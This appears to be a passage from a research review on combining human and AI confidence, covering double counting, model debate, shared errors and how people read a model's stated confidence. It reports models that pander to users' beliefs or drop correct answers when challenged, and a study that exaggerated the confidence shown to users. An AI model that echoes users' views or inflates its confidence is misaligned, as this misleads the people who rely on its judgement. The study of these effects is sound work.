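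In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four leading models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" They also asked the models for numerical confidence. Some models gave up correct answers, while others resisted the challenges and had confidence that better matched their correctness. The models' initial accuracy did not explain these differences.

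The broadest data on current models measure how far their expressed beliefs follow the user's. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, gave 18 models about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual claims. The prompts implied different degrees of belief in a claim but were written to contain no new evidence about it. Other language models then estimated the probability that each prompt (v) and each reply (c) expressed, and the researchers fitted a line for each claim:

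$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The Pander Score is the average slope β multiplied by 100. It was about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A model with a score of 28 that expresses 40% belief in a claim to a user who seems 20% sure would express about 60% to a user who seems 80% sure.

Scores were much higher when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted than when they discussed the claim. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the leading models ranged from 17 to 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim mattered to the user. A doctor who asks a model for a pneumonia treatment plan might get less resistance than one who asks whether the patient has pneumonia.

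The scores also depend on which of two language models wrote the prompts. In conversation, every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. Claude Fable 5's score of about zero is therefore an average over prompts that influenced it differently.

A Pander Score measures independence from the user, not calibration, so a model with a score of zero may still be overconfident.

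## What goes wrong when a team pools confidence formed after exposure

The rules for combining a person's and a model's answers assume that each member's confidence rests on that member's own evidence. A model that has seen the person's opinion breaks this assumption, even if it weighs the opinion perfectly. Its confidence then reflects the person's evidence as well as its own, so adding the person's confidence counts the person's evidence twice.

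### How a team counts an opinion twice

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the outset. Let h be the log-odds of A on the person's evidence and m the log-odds of A on the model's own evidence. If their errors are unrelated, the correct log-odds for the team are h + m. If the model sees the person's opinion before it answers, we can write its exposed confidence, in log-odds, as

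$$r=m+\lambda h$$

where λ is the weight the model gives to the person's opinion. A model with a λ of 0 ignores the opinion, one with a λ of 1 gives it exactly the weight it deserves, and one with a higher λ gives it too much. If the team now adds the person's confidence, the result is

$$h+r=m+(1+\lambda)h$$

Suppose the person is 70% sure of A (h = 0.85) and the model alone is 60% sure of B (m = −0.41). The correct sum is 0.44, or a 61% probability of A. The table shows what the team gets instead.

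| How the model treats the person's opinion | λ | Model's probability of A | Team's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees it | 0 | 40% | 61% |
| Gives it the right weight | 1 | 61% | 78% |
| Gives it twice the right weight | 2 | 78% | 89% |

The factor of two in the last row is only an illustration. Gemma gave opposing advice more weight than that, while other models gave advice too little weight in other tasks.

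In the middle row, the model's 61% is the correct probability given everything it has seen, and the person's 70% is correct given the person's evidence, but the team's 78% is 17 points too high. A calibration test of the model's confidence after exposure would not detect this error, because it arises only when the team combines the two numbers.

Repeated exchanges make the error grow. Suppose the person and the model keep telling each other their latest confidence, and each treats the other's number as new evidence. After the person reports 70%, the model moves to 61% for A. The person then moves from 70% to 78%, the model to 85%, and the person to 95%. By then they have exchanged four messages without any new evidence about the question, and the correct probability is still 61%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train models to distinguish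 relayed beliefs from new evidence, which reduced this kind of amplification in a simulation.

### What each rule does with exposed confidence

On a question with two equally likely answers, the maximum-confidence rule and the sum of log-odds choose the same answer, so double counting affects their choices in the same way. If the person favours A and the model's own evidence favours B, the team chooses B only if the model's solo log-odds are more than 1 + λ times the person's. When the person is 70% sure, the model's solo confidence should only need to exceed 70%, but it has to exceed 84% if λ is 1 and 93% if λ is 2. The model that was 80% sure of an embolism was below the 84% threshold, so the team followed the doctor.

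We can estimate how many correct answers the team loses this way with the model of the contrast task, in which members' errors are independent and normally distributed. The next table gives the team's accuracy when it adds its members' log-odds.

| λ | Person and model both right 75% of the time | Person right 60% of the time, model 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 76% |
| 1 | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | 80% | 74% |

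When the members are equally good, double counting makes the team get only a few more answers wrong. When the person is much weaker and the model overweights their opinion, the team does worse than the model alone. These errors can distort the team's probability more than its choices. In the example with the 70% and the 60%, the team chooses A in every row, but a doctor who orders another scan whenever the probability is below 75% would order one at 61% and skip it at 78%.

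A logistic regression produces the same error if the team fits it to solo confidence and then applies it to exposed confidence. Suppose its inputs are log-odds and fitting it to past cases gave both members a weight of 1. The formula is then just the sum of the log-odds, which gives 78% or 89% in the example.

Fitting the regression to exposed confidence can solve the problem. The correct log-odds are h + m, which we can rewrite in terms of the two numbers the team actually has:

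$$h+m=r+(1-\lambda)h$$

With enough past cases, the regression gives the model a weight of 1 and the person a weight of 1 − λ. If λ is 1, the person's weight is zero because the model's number already includes the person's contribution. If λ is 2, the person's weight is −1, which removes the excess from the model's number. The model's 78% then becomes 1.29 − 0.85 = 0.44 in log-odds, which is the correct 61%.

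A team that knows λ can also recover the model's own evidence, as m = r − λh. Both corrections require λ to be stable. If the team assumes λ is 1 when it is actually 2, it will conclude that the model's own evidence supports A at 61%, when that evidence supports B at 60%. Since λ depends on the prompt, the team would have to refit its correction whenever it changed how the prompt presents the person's opinion.

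No correction works if the model switches all or nothing, as Gemma nearly did. Suppose a model adopts the person's answer, A, at the person's 70% confidence whenever its own confidence in B is below 77%. It then gives the same report whether its own confidence in B was 51% or 76%, although the correct team answer is A at 69% confidence in the first case and B at 58% in the second. The team can infer from the report only that the model's confidence in B was below 77%, so no formula can give the correct answer in both cases.

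Switching also makes agreement weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a model 60% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree without having seen each other's answers, they are right 78% of the time. Now suppose the model sees the person's answer first and switches to it in 85% of the cases where they would have disagreed, whether or not the person is right. They then agree on 93% of questions and are right on 71% of those. The model's agreement now raises the probability that the person is right by about one point, compared with eight points when it answered alone.

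### Forecasting models that see the crowd's estimate

Forecasting offers a practical test of these ideas because crowds and markets publish probabilities that researchers can either show to a model or combine with its forecast afterwards. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, on topics such as interest rates, conflict in the Middle East and space travel. GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models at the time, each forecast every question three times. After each forecast, the researchers told the model the human forecasters' median and invited it to revise its answer, warning it against both ignoring the crowd and relying on it too much.

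The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is the simple average of the model's solo forecast and the human median.

| Model | Solo forecast | After seeing the human median | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved after they saw the crowd's estimate, but combining each model's original forecast with that estimate by a formula, without any information about the questions, gave better results. The difference between the last two columns is statistically significant for both models, although the test overstates its certainty by treating the three runs on each question as separate observations. Schoenegger and colleagues did not test pooling the revised forecasts with the human median again.

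The models gave their forecasts as ranges, which narrowed when the human median fell inside them, from 17.8 to 14.2 percentage points for GPT-4 and from 11.7 to 8.3 for Claude 2. The extra certainty is reasonable, but a team counts the crowd's agreement twice if it treats the narrower range as the model's own certainty and then adds that agreement as further support.

To see when a model's forecast adds anything to a crowd's, let q be the crowd's probability, p the model's and y the outcome. Moving the crowd's forecast a fraction w of the way towards the model's changes the average squared error by

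$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p-q)^2\big]-2w\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p-q)(y-q)\big]$$

Moving the crowd's estimate slightly towards the model's helps only if the second average is positive, meaning that the model's estimate tends to be above the crowd's when the crowd's is too low and below it when the crowd's is too high. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) finds the same condition for forecasts that combine models with outside sources. It concludes that neither a model's confidence nor its accuracy alone is enough to decide whether to include it. The model's corrections were smaller for markets and crowds with more participants, perhaps because their forecasts already reflected more of the model's information.

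The formula also shows when changing w can undo the effect of exposure. If a model moves halfway to the crowd's estimate on every question after seeing it, p − q halves, and doubling w restores the original combination. If the model moves closer on some questions but not on others, no single w restores it. If the model copies the crowd, p − q is zero and the model adds nothing. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were closer to the first case, since their revisions grew with their distance from the human median (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87).

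*AIA Forecaster* (2025) used a regression to estimate how much weight to give a model-based forecasting system and the market price, with the two weights constrained to sum to one. On one set of market questions, the system was more accurate than the market and received a weight of about 0.87. The market's weight was 0.14, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.58, so it is unclear whether the price added much. On a set of more heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but including the system's forecast still improved the combination. A less accurate team member can therefore be useful if its disagreements contain information.

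How a model receives a market's probability affects whether it uses that probability well. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets in which people bet on whether a company will mention a particular word. Models that received the market's probability as plain context, along with news and transcripts, forecast less accurately than the market. Asking the model to start from the market's probability and revise it, then mixing the result with the market's probability, produced forecasts more accurate than the market's.

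This mixture uses the market price twice and still works, because mixing differs from adding log-odds. A mixture of 70% and 61% lies between them, whereas adding their log-odds gives 78%. Mixing in the price again can also help when the model's forecast has moved too far from a good price, but it can't recover evidence that the model lost by copying the price.

A forecasting model that is given a crowd's estimate can look skilled without contributing anything. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the crowd's estimate was the most powerful single input on market questions, and repeating it scored well. A team should therefore compare such a model with the crowd whose estimate it was given, not with a model that had no crowd estimate.

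### Confidence after discussion in teams of models

Most of the direct evidence on pooling after exposure comes from teams with only language models. In a typical "debate", several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. Some systems then weight the final votes by confidence. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes one such system, ReConcile (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which rescales the models' verbal confidence, adds up the weights behind each answer, and passes the reasoning of confident models to those that disagree.

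*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of debate, weighting answers by confidence raises the average belief in the correct answer from round to round. The proof assumes that more confident answers are more likely to be correct, an assumption that debate itself can undermine.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was consistently smaller when models debated than when they revised their answers alone. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a Ministral model reported an average confidence of 98.1% after debate but was right 14.4% of the time. In more than half of the Ministral and Qwen teams, every member reported exactly the same confidence, so confidence could not be used to break ties.

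Confidence weighting also achieves little if the confidence ratings barely vary. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied teams of up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model gave almost all its answers a verbal confidence of 85 or more out of 100, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with its token probabilities. Weighting votes by verbal confidence therefore gave essentially the same results as counting them equally.

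If every vote has a weight between 85 and 100, one dissenter at 100 can't outweigh two members at 85, and five dissenters at 100 can't outweigh six members at 85. When there are only two answers, the weights can only break ties in teams of fewer than 13. In teams of 13 or more, they can also overturn a one-vote majority.

Using token probability instead changed team accuracy only slightly. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried weighting votes by it, discarding the least confident quarter of votes, and adopting the single most confident answer (the maximum-confidence rule). Accuracy differed from that of a plain vote by at most about five percentage points, and by less than 1.3 points on average on each of three tests.

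The clearest evidence of double counting comes from Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*. They paired 14 open models and tested 30 combinations of model pair and dataset. The datasets covered academic questions, reading comprehension, hate speech and the detection of an author's stance. Each model answered alone, read its partner's reasoning and answered again. They measured each model's confidence at both stages and calibrated all four scores on separate questions.

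Their main method first keeps each model's solo answer and confidence unless the debate raised that model's confidence by more than a fitted threshold. It then combines the two models' confidences. If the models agree, it adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident model's answer and subtracts the other model's log-odds from the more confident model's.

The combined confidence was too high, although every number that went into it had been calibrated. The researchers therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount w, fitted to separate questions:

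$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\,(\ell_1+\ell_2)$$

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds of two models that agree. If their evidence were independent, w would be 1. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two models each gave an answer 80% confidence, their combined confidence would be 94% without the discount and 86% with the median w. Across the main method's settings, the discount reduced expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token confidence and from 0.112 to 0.063 for verbal confidence.

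The discount changed none of the main method's answers and barely changed how well its confidence ranked them, because multiplying all the log-odds by the same number preserves their order. A constant overlap is therefore easy to correct, but a single discount doesn't separate the answers a model reached on its own evidence from those it adopted from its partner. Selection may also account for some of the discount, since a method that accepts a revised answer because its confidence rose will tend to select confidence values that are too high, even if the models' evidence doesn't overlap.

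Elahi and colleagues also found evidence against discarding everything a model says after exposure. Adding up only the log-odds of the solo answers produced significantly worse confidence than the full method. A weighted vote that used all four numbers did about as well as the main method. The models had read each other's reasoning, which can reveal a mistake that a bare answer can't, so their revised answers contained some new information.

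Discarding the solo answers and using only the answers after debate lowered a standard accuracy score by 3 to 8 points on four of the five datasets, but raised it by 4 points on the academic questions. The main method stayed close to the better solo model or improved on it.

Debate also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, as the calculation for the person and the model predicts. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same small model debate their answers to questions over several rounds. In a control condition, the copies revised their answers equally often but never saw each other's. Debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers. But compared with the control, it raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points, depending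 on the model.

The researchers converted these shared mistakes into an effective number of independent voters. If the correctness of N members has an average correlation of ρ, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

A group of three counts as three voters if its members' errors are unrelated, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After 12 rounds on questions where the copies had initially disagreed, three debating copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and soon became unanimous usually settled on the initial majority's answer.

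### Errors that models share without any contact

Even without debate, the three copies in the control condition were equivalent to only about two independent voters. Models can make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar text, and keeping their answers private doesn't prevent this.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated this source of error from the effects of exposure. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million estimates before any communication. The researchers measured each error on a logarithmic scale, so that an error of 1 means the estimate was ten times too high, and split it into three parts:

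$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the additional error common to all its answers to question j, and u_jk is the remaining error of answer k. Averaging many answers removes only u_jk. Because c_j accounted for a median of 91% of the variance, teams of 30 copies had only 1.7% less error than a single copy. If each copy had been equally likely to err high or low, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

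The researchers then let teams of five copies debate for two rounds. The spread of their estimates fell by 93%, but the common error stayed the same size. In 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same final number on most questions. In a second dataset, copies that revised without seeing each other's answers became more spread out but did at least as well. Exposure therefore caused the agreement but not the common error, which was there from the start. Lorenz and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose estimates converged without becoming significantly more accurate.

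Because of a software fault, some of these models received incorrect versions of their peers' estimates, but excluding the affected teams barely changed the results for identical copies. All the models were small or medium-sized and answered without extended reasoning.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If several models rely only on the same internal representation of a case, adding more of them cannot reduce their error below a certain level, and no analysis of their answers alone can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one. For example, if the representation makes an embolism look like pneumonia, a hundred models that share it will all diagnose pneumonia.

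Using different models helps somewhat. In the Fermi study, the errors of two answers correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average of their single-model teams, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

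Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar trade-off in debates. The next table compares teams of Qwen copies with teams split equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. Diversity is the effective number of different answers a team approaches as it grows, and accuracy is for teams of 30.

| Test | Diversity: Qwen only | Diversity: mixed | Accuracy: Qwen only | Accuracy: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
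| Hard academic questions | 1.2 | 1.9 | 57.9% | 44.5% |
| Hard arithmetic | 1.8 | 2.9 | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 1.2 | 1.8 | 31.8% | 30.3% |

Mixed teams were more diverse on all three tests, but they were clearly more accurate only on arithmetic and did much worse on the academic questions. They answered only a subset of the questions, so small differences mean little. A new member helps a team only if it is accurate enough and its errors differ from the other members' errors. Steyvers and colleagues found the same for people and image-recognition programs.

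Leading commercial models may also share errors, but the best-known figure is hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models never saw each other's answers, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like one source with some noise added.

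The calculation exaggerates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If questions resolve "yes" half the time, two calibrated forecasters with a Brier score of 0.18 will have an error correlation of 0.18/0.25 = 0.72, even if their errors are independent once the outcome is known. The three models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18. They were not perfectly calibrated, so the comparison is rough, but most of the 0.77 correlation could arise without any shared mistakes.

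In a human-AI team, it matters more whether the model shares the person's errors. Spiro compared the topics on which the models and human forecasters were too high or too low before the release of ChatGPT. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, but the comparison covers only five topics and is not statistically significant. A correlation like this would make sense if models learned human biases from human text. Steyvers and colleagues directly estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and an image-recognition program. A language model could share more errors with people because it is trained on human writing.

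Errors shared through training and errors shared through exposure need different corrections. A team can estimate the errors shared through training from past cases that the person and the model judged separately, and the estimate should hold for similar cases as long as neither the person nor the model changes much. Errors shared through exposure depend on what the model sees and how the prompt presents it. Elahi and colleagues' discount of 0.65 combines both kinds, so a team can't apply it to models that answered separately or to a person whose errors overlap less with the model's.

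### Letting a model do the pooling

A team could tell a capable model how its sources depend on each other and let the model combine their reports, instead of using a formula. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on artificial problems with an exact answer. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each supplied three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source from 0, where each report was independent evidence, to 1, where all three were copies.

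The prompt gave the model all these numbers, including the correlation. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if the correlation is 0, as one if it is 1, and as somewhere between one and three if it is in between. The table compares the correct weight with the weight Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, gave these reports.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
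|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku counted three copies almost as three separate reports, even though the prompt described how they were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weights at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. Leading models can therefore avoid double counting when they are told how their evidence overlaps.

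Telling models to count each source once was a poor substitute for knowing whether the reports were copies or independent. The instruction made Haiku's probabilities more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. It also made Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate on independent reports, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence. Telling a model to ignore the person's opinion as a duplicate would also discard useful evidence whenever the opinion contained something new.

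These problems supplied information that a real team rarely has. A doctor can tell a model that a colleague's 61% already takes the doctor's opinion into account, but usually can't say how much weight the colleague gave it. Models respond less reliably when the description is only verbal. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims about invented people from several news reports, sometimes with a note that all the reports reprinted a single wire story. The note did not significantly change the judgements of two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2. With the note, Gemini Flash accepted 79% of the claims when there were three copies and 20% when there were ten. Three reprints of a story are the same evidence as ten, so a model that simply counted the copies as one report would have accepted the claims equally often in both cases.

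## How people respond to a model's stated confidence

In many teams, a person rather than a formula makes the final decision after seeing the model's answer and confidence, so the result depends on how that person weighs the model's confidence against their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence in one's own answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of adopting it would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), more confident people also handed fewer decisions to an AI than less confident people who held the same belief about its accuracy.

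People who misjudge their own accuracy misuse advice. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that people who predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help made more errors when their confidence in their own predictions didn't match whether those predictions were right. Considering why they might be wrong brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, as did feedback on how well their confidence had matched their results. In a further experiment, people with better-calibrated confidence made better decisions and rejected correct advice less often, but they accepted incorrect advice as often as before.

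### How people's confidence moves towards the model's

A person's confidence is also related to the model's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, not a language model. It was right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

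During the middle stage, participants answered each question and stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to it. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's. The table shows how much this gap shrank from the first stage, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Participants | While working with the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback on correct answers | 0.53 | 0.41 |
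| With feedback after each question | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

How people worked with the AI made no detectable difference to how their confidence changed. A third of the participants received its advice and made the final decision, a third worked under the maximum-confidence rule, and a third only watched the AI decide. Watching was apparently enough to change people's confidence, as it is when people match each other's confidence.

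Participants' accuracy did not change between stages, so the shift affected their calibration. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% made their overconfidence worse. The shift improved calibration for the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and up to a point for the 44 who were underconfident. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation fell to 0.06 while they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, so a participant's average confidence no longer indicated their ability.

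Some of the rise in participants' confidence may have been reasonable, because frequent agreement with a competent AI is evidence of one's own ability. Practice could also have made people more confident, and Li and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without the AI throughout. However, some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise would not explain.

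Under the maximum-confidence rule, teams whose human member was badly calibrated made less accurate decisions (a correlation of −0.43). The correlation doesn't show that the shift in confidence caused the errors, because a less accurate person will usually be both worse calibrated and a worse partner.

Among participants who made the final decision themselves, confidence moved still closer to the AI's after they saw its advice. The gap between their average confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 points for their initial answers to 3.0 points for their final ones. Much of this shift could be justified, since the final answer also draws on the AI's evidence. But a team that combined the person's final confidence with the AI's would count that evidence twice.

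### Why an adviser's discrimination matters

A model's confidence helps a person most when it shows which of the model's answers to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this with 110 people who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials and learned the correct answer after each trial.

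The experiment was based on a formula for the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker. Let c be the person's accuracy, assumed to be the same on every question, and θ the AI's accuracy. Let d be the difference between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in log-odds and divided by the standard deviation. An ideal decision-maker who follows the AI only above the threshold where the two are equally accurate is right with probability

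$$\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]+c\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr]$$

$$r=\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{c}{1-c}-\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)-\frac{d}{2}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the threshold, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that fall below it. So θ[1 − Φ(r)] is the share of cases in which the AI is right and the person accepts its answer. The rest of the formula is the share in which the person rejects the AI's answer and answers correctly on their own.

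Participants were right 55% of the time before seeing the AI's answer. The table compares their final accuracy with the formula's prediction for c = 55%.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Participants' final accuracy | Ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

Among the AIs with 66% accuracy, better discrimination raised people's final accuracy by 11 points, which was most of the possible benefit. Participants in the last group were slightly more accurate on their own (57%), which is enough to explain why they beat the prediction in the table.

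The AI with 55% accuracy helped people more than three of the more accurate ones. To see why, suppose adviser A is right 66% of the time and always equally confident, while adviser B is right 55% of the time and confident only when right. A person does best with A by always following it, which makes them right 66% of the time. With B, they can accept the confident answers, which are all right, and use their own judgement for the other 45%. If they are right on 55% of those, they are right about 80% of the time overall.

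In this example, adviser B is better than adviser A only for people who are right more than about a quarter of the time. Someone who is right 10% of the time would reach 60% accuracy with B and 66% with A.

### Calibrated and exaggerated confidence

The evidence on whether better calibration helps is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* cites several studies in which better-calibrated AI confidence improved joint decisions. But *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people sometimes decide better when the confidence they see is deliberately exaggerated.

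Participants answered 32 two-option questions about one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. They then saw advice and could adjust their answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, used in place of an AI's, and it was roughly calibrated. People changed their answer by more than a small amount only about half the time.

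Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model of how people react to advice and used it to choose the most helpful way to exaggerate the advice's confidence. They replaced the advice's log-odds ℓ with αℓ + β, where a higher α makes the displayed confidence rise faster and a higher β raises its minimum. When α = 1 and β = 0, the display is unchanged. When β = 1, even advice barely better than a guess appears with at least 73% confidence.

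In new experiments with 50 people per task, half of whom saw exaggerated confidence, the exaggeration raised final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. For British participants, the gain was 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gains were larger on these two tasks than on sarcasm and income. The advice on paintings and cities was right about 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% to 71% of the time. On sarcasm and income, the advice was right 78% of the time and people alone 70% to 73%. None of the participants were experts, and they received no feedback that could have taught them to distrust the displayed confidence. The researchers acknowledge that exaggerating confidence can mislead users and advise against doing it in practice.

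*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration by itself had almost no effect on how people responded to a model's predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated loan applications before and after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. Calibrating the models reduced their calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Yet people trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated models equally, and their decisions correlated about equally with both models' predictions.

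The correlation did increase when the researchers adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive them. In prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a stated probability p has the psychological weight

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

At the study's γ of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The adjusted display compensates by showing more extreme numbers, which exaggerate the model's confidence. Part of the higher correlation may be arithmetic, since spreading the displayed numbers further apart can raise a correlation even if people don't read them any better. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the model, not how often they were right.

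These findings are compatible if people give advice too little weight. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 30% chance of an embolism. A model puts the chance of an embolism at 80%, and she gives its estimate half the weight it deserves. In log-odds, she reaches −0.85 + 0.69 = −0.15, or a 46% probability of an embolism, and treats the patient for pneumonia. With full weight, she would reach the correct probability, 63%. She would also reach 63% at half weight if the display showed 94%, which doubles the model's log-odds.

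The same display would mislead a colleague who gives advice its full weight. If he were 90% sure of pneumonia, he would conclude that an embolism was 64% likely, when the correct figure is 31%. To choose the right amount of exaggeration, a designer would have to know how much each user discounts the advice. Exaggeration also doesn't help when a formula combines the answers, because the formula doesn't discount them.

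It is unsurprising that calibration alone had a small effect. The uncalibrated models in the study by Nizri and colleagues were off by less than nine points on average, so calibrating them would rarely have changed their stated confidence enough to change a decision. In the coloured-dots experiment, by contrast, the AIs differed greatly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and participants could learn from feedback what that confidence meant.

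### What readers infer from a model's explanation

Users of a language model usually see no numerical confidence score, so they have to judge its confidence from its words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. In one experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they took from token probabilities for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and from P(True) for GPT-4o.

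| Model | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did so only slightly better than chance. Readers also generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers.

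In a second experiment with 179 people, the explanations varied in length and began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people became more confident, but no more accurate, when they saw an explanation along with the AI's prediction.

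Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these trials, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the models' usual explanations. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, since knowing when to doubt a model is useful only to someone who has a better answer or can find one. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's.

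People's responses also depend on which parts of an answer are marked as uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the model more without making them better at detecting its errors. A single rating for the whole answer and marks on the relations between its parts both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. But people shown the relation marks also checked fewer links and did fewer web searches, so a display meant to encourage caution can replace verification.

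### Several advisers who agree

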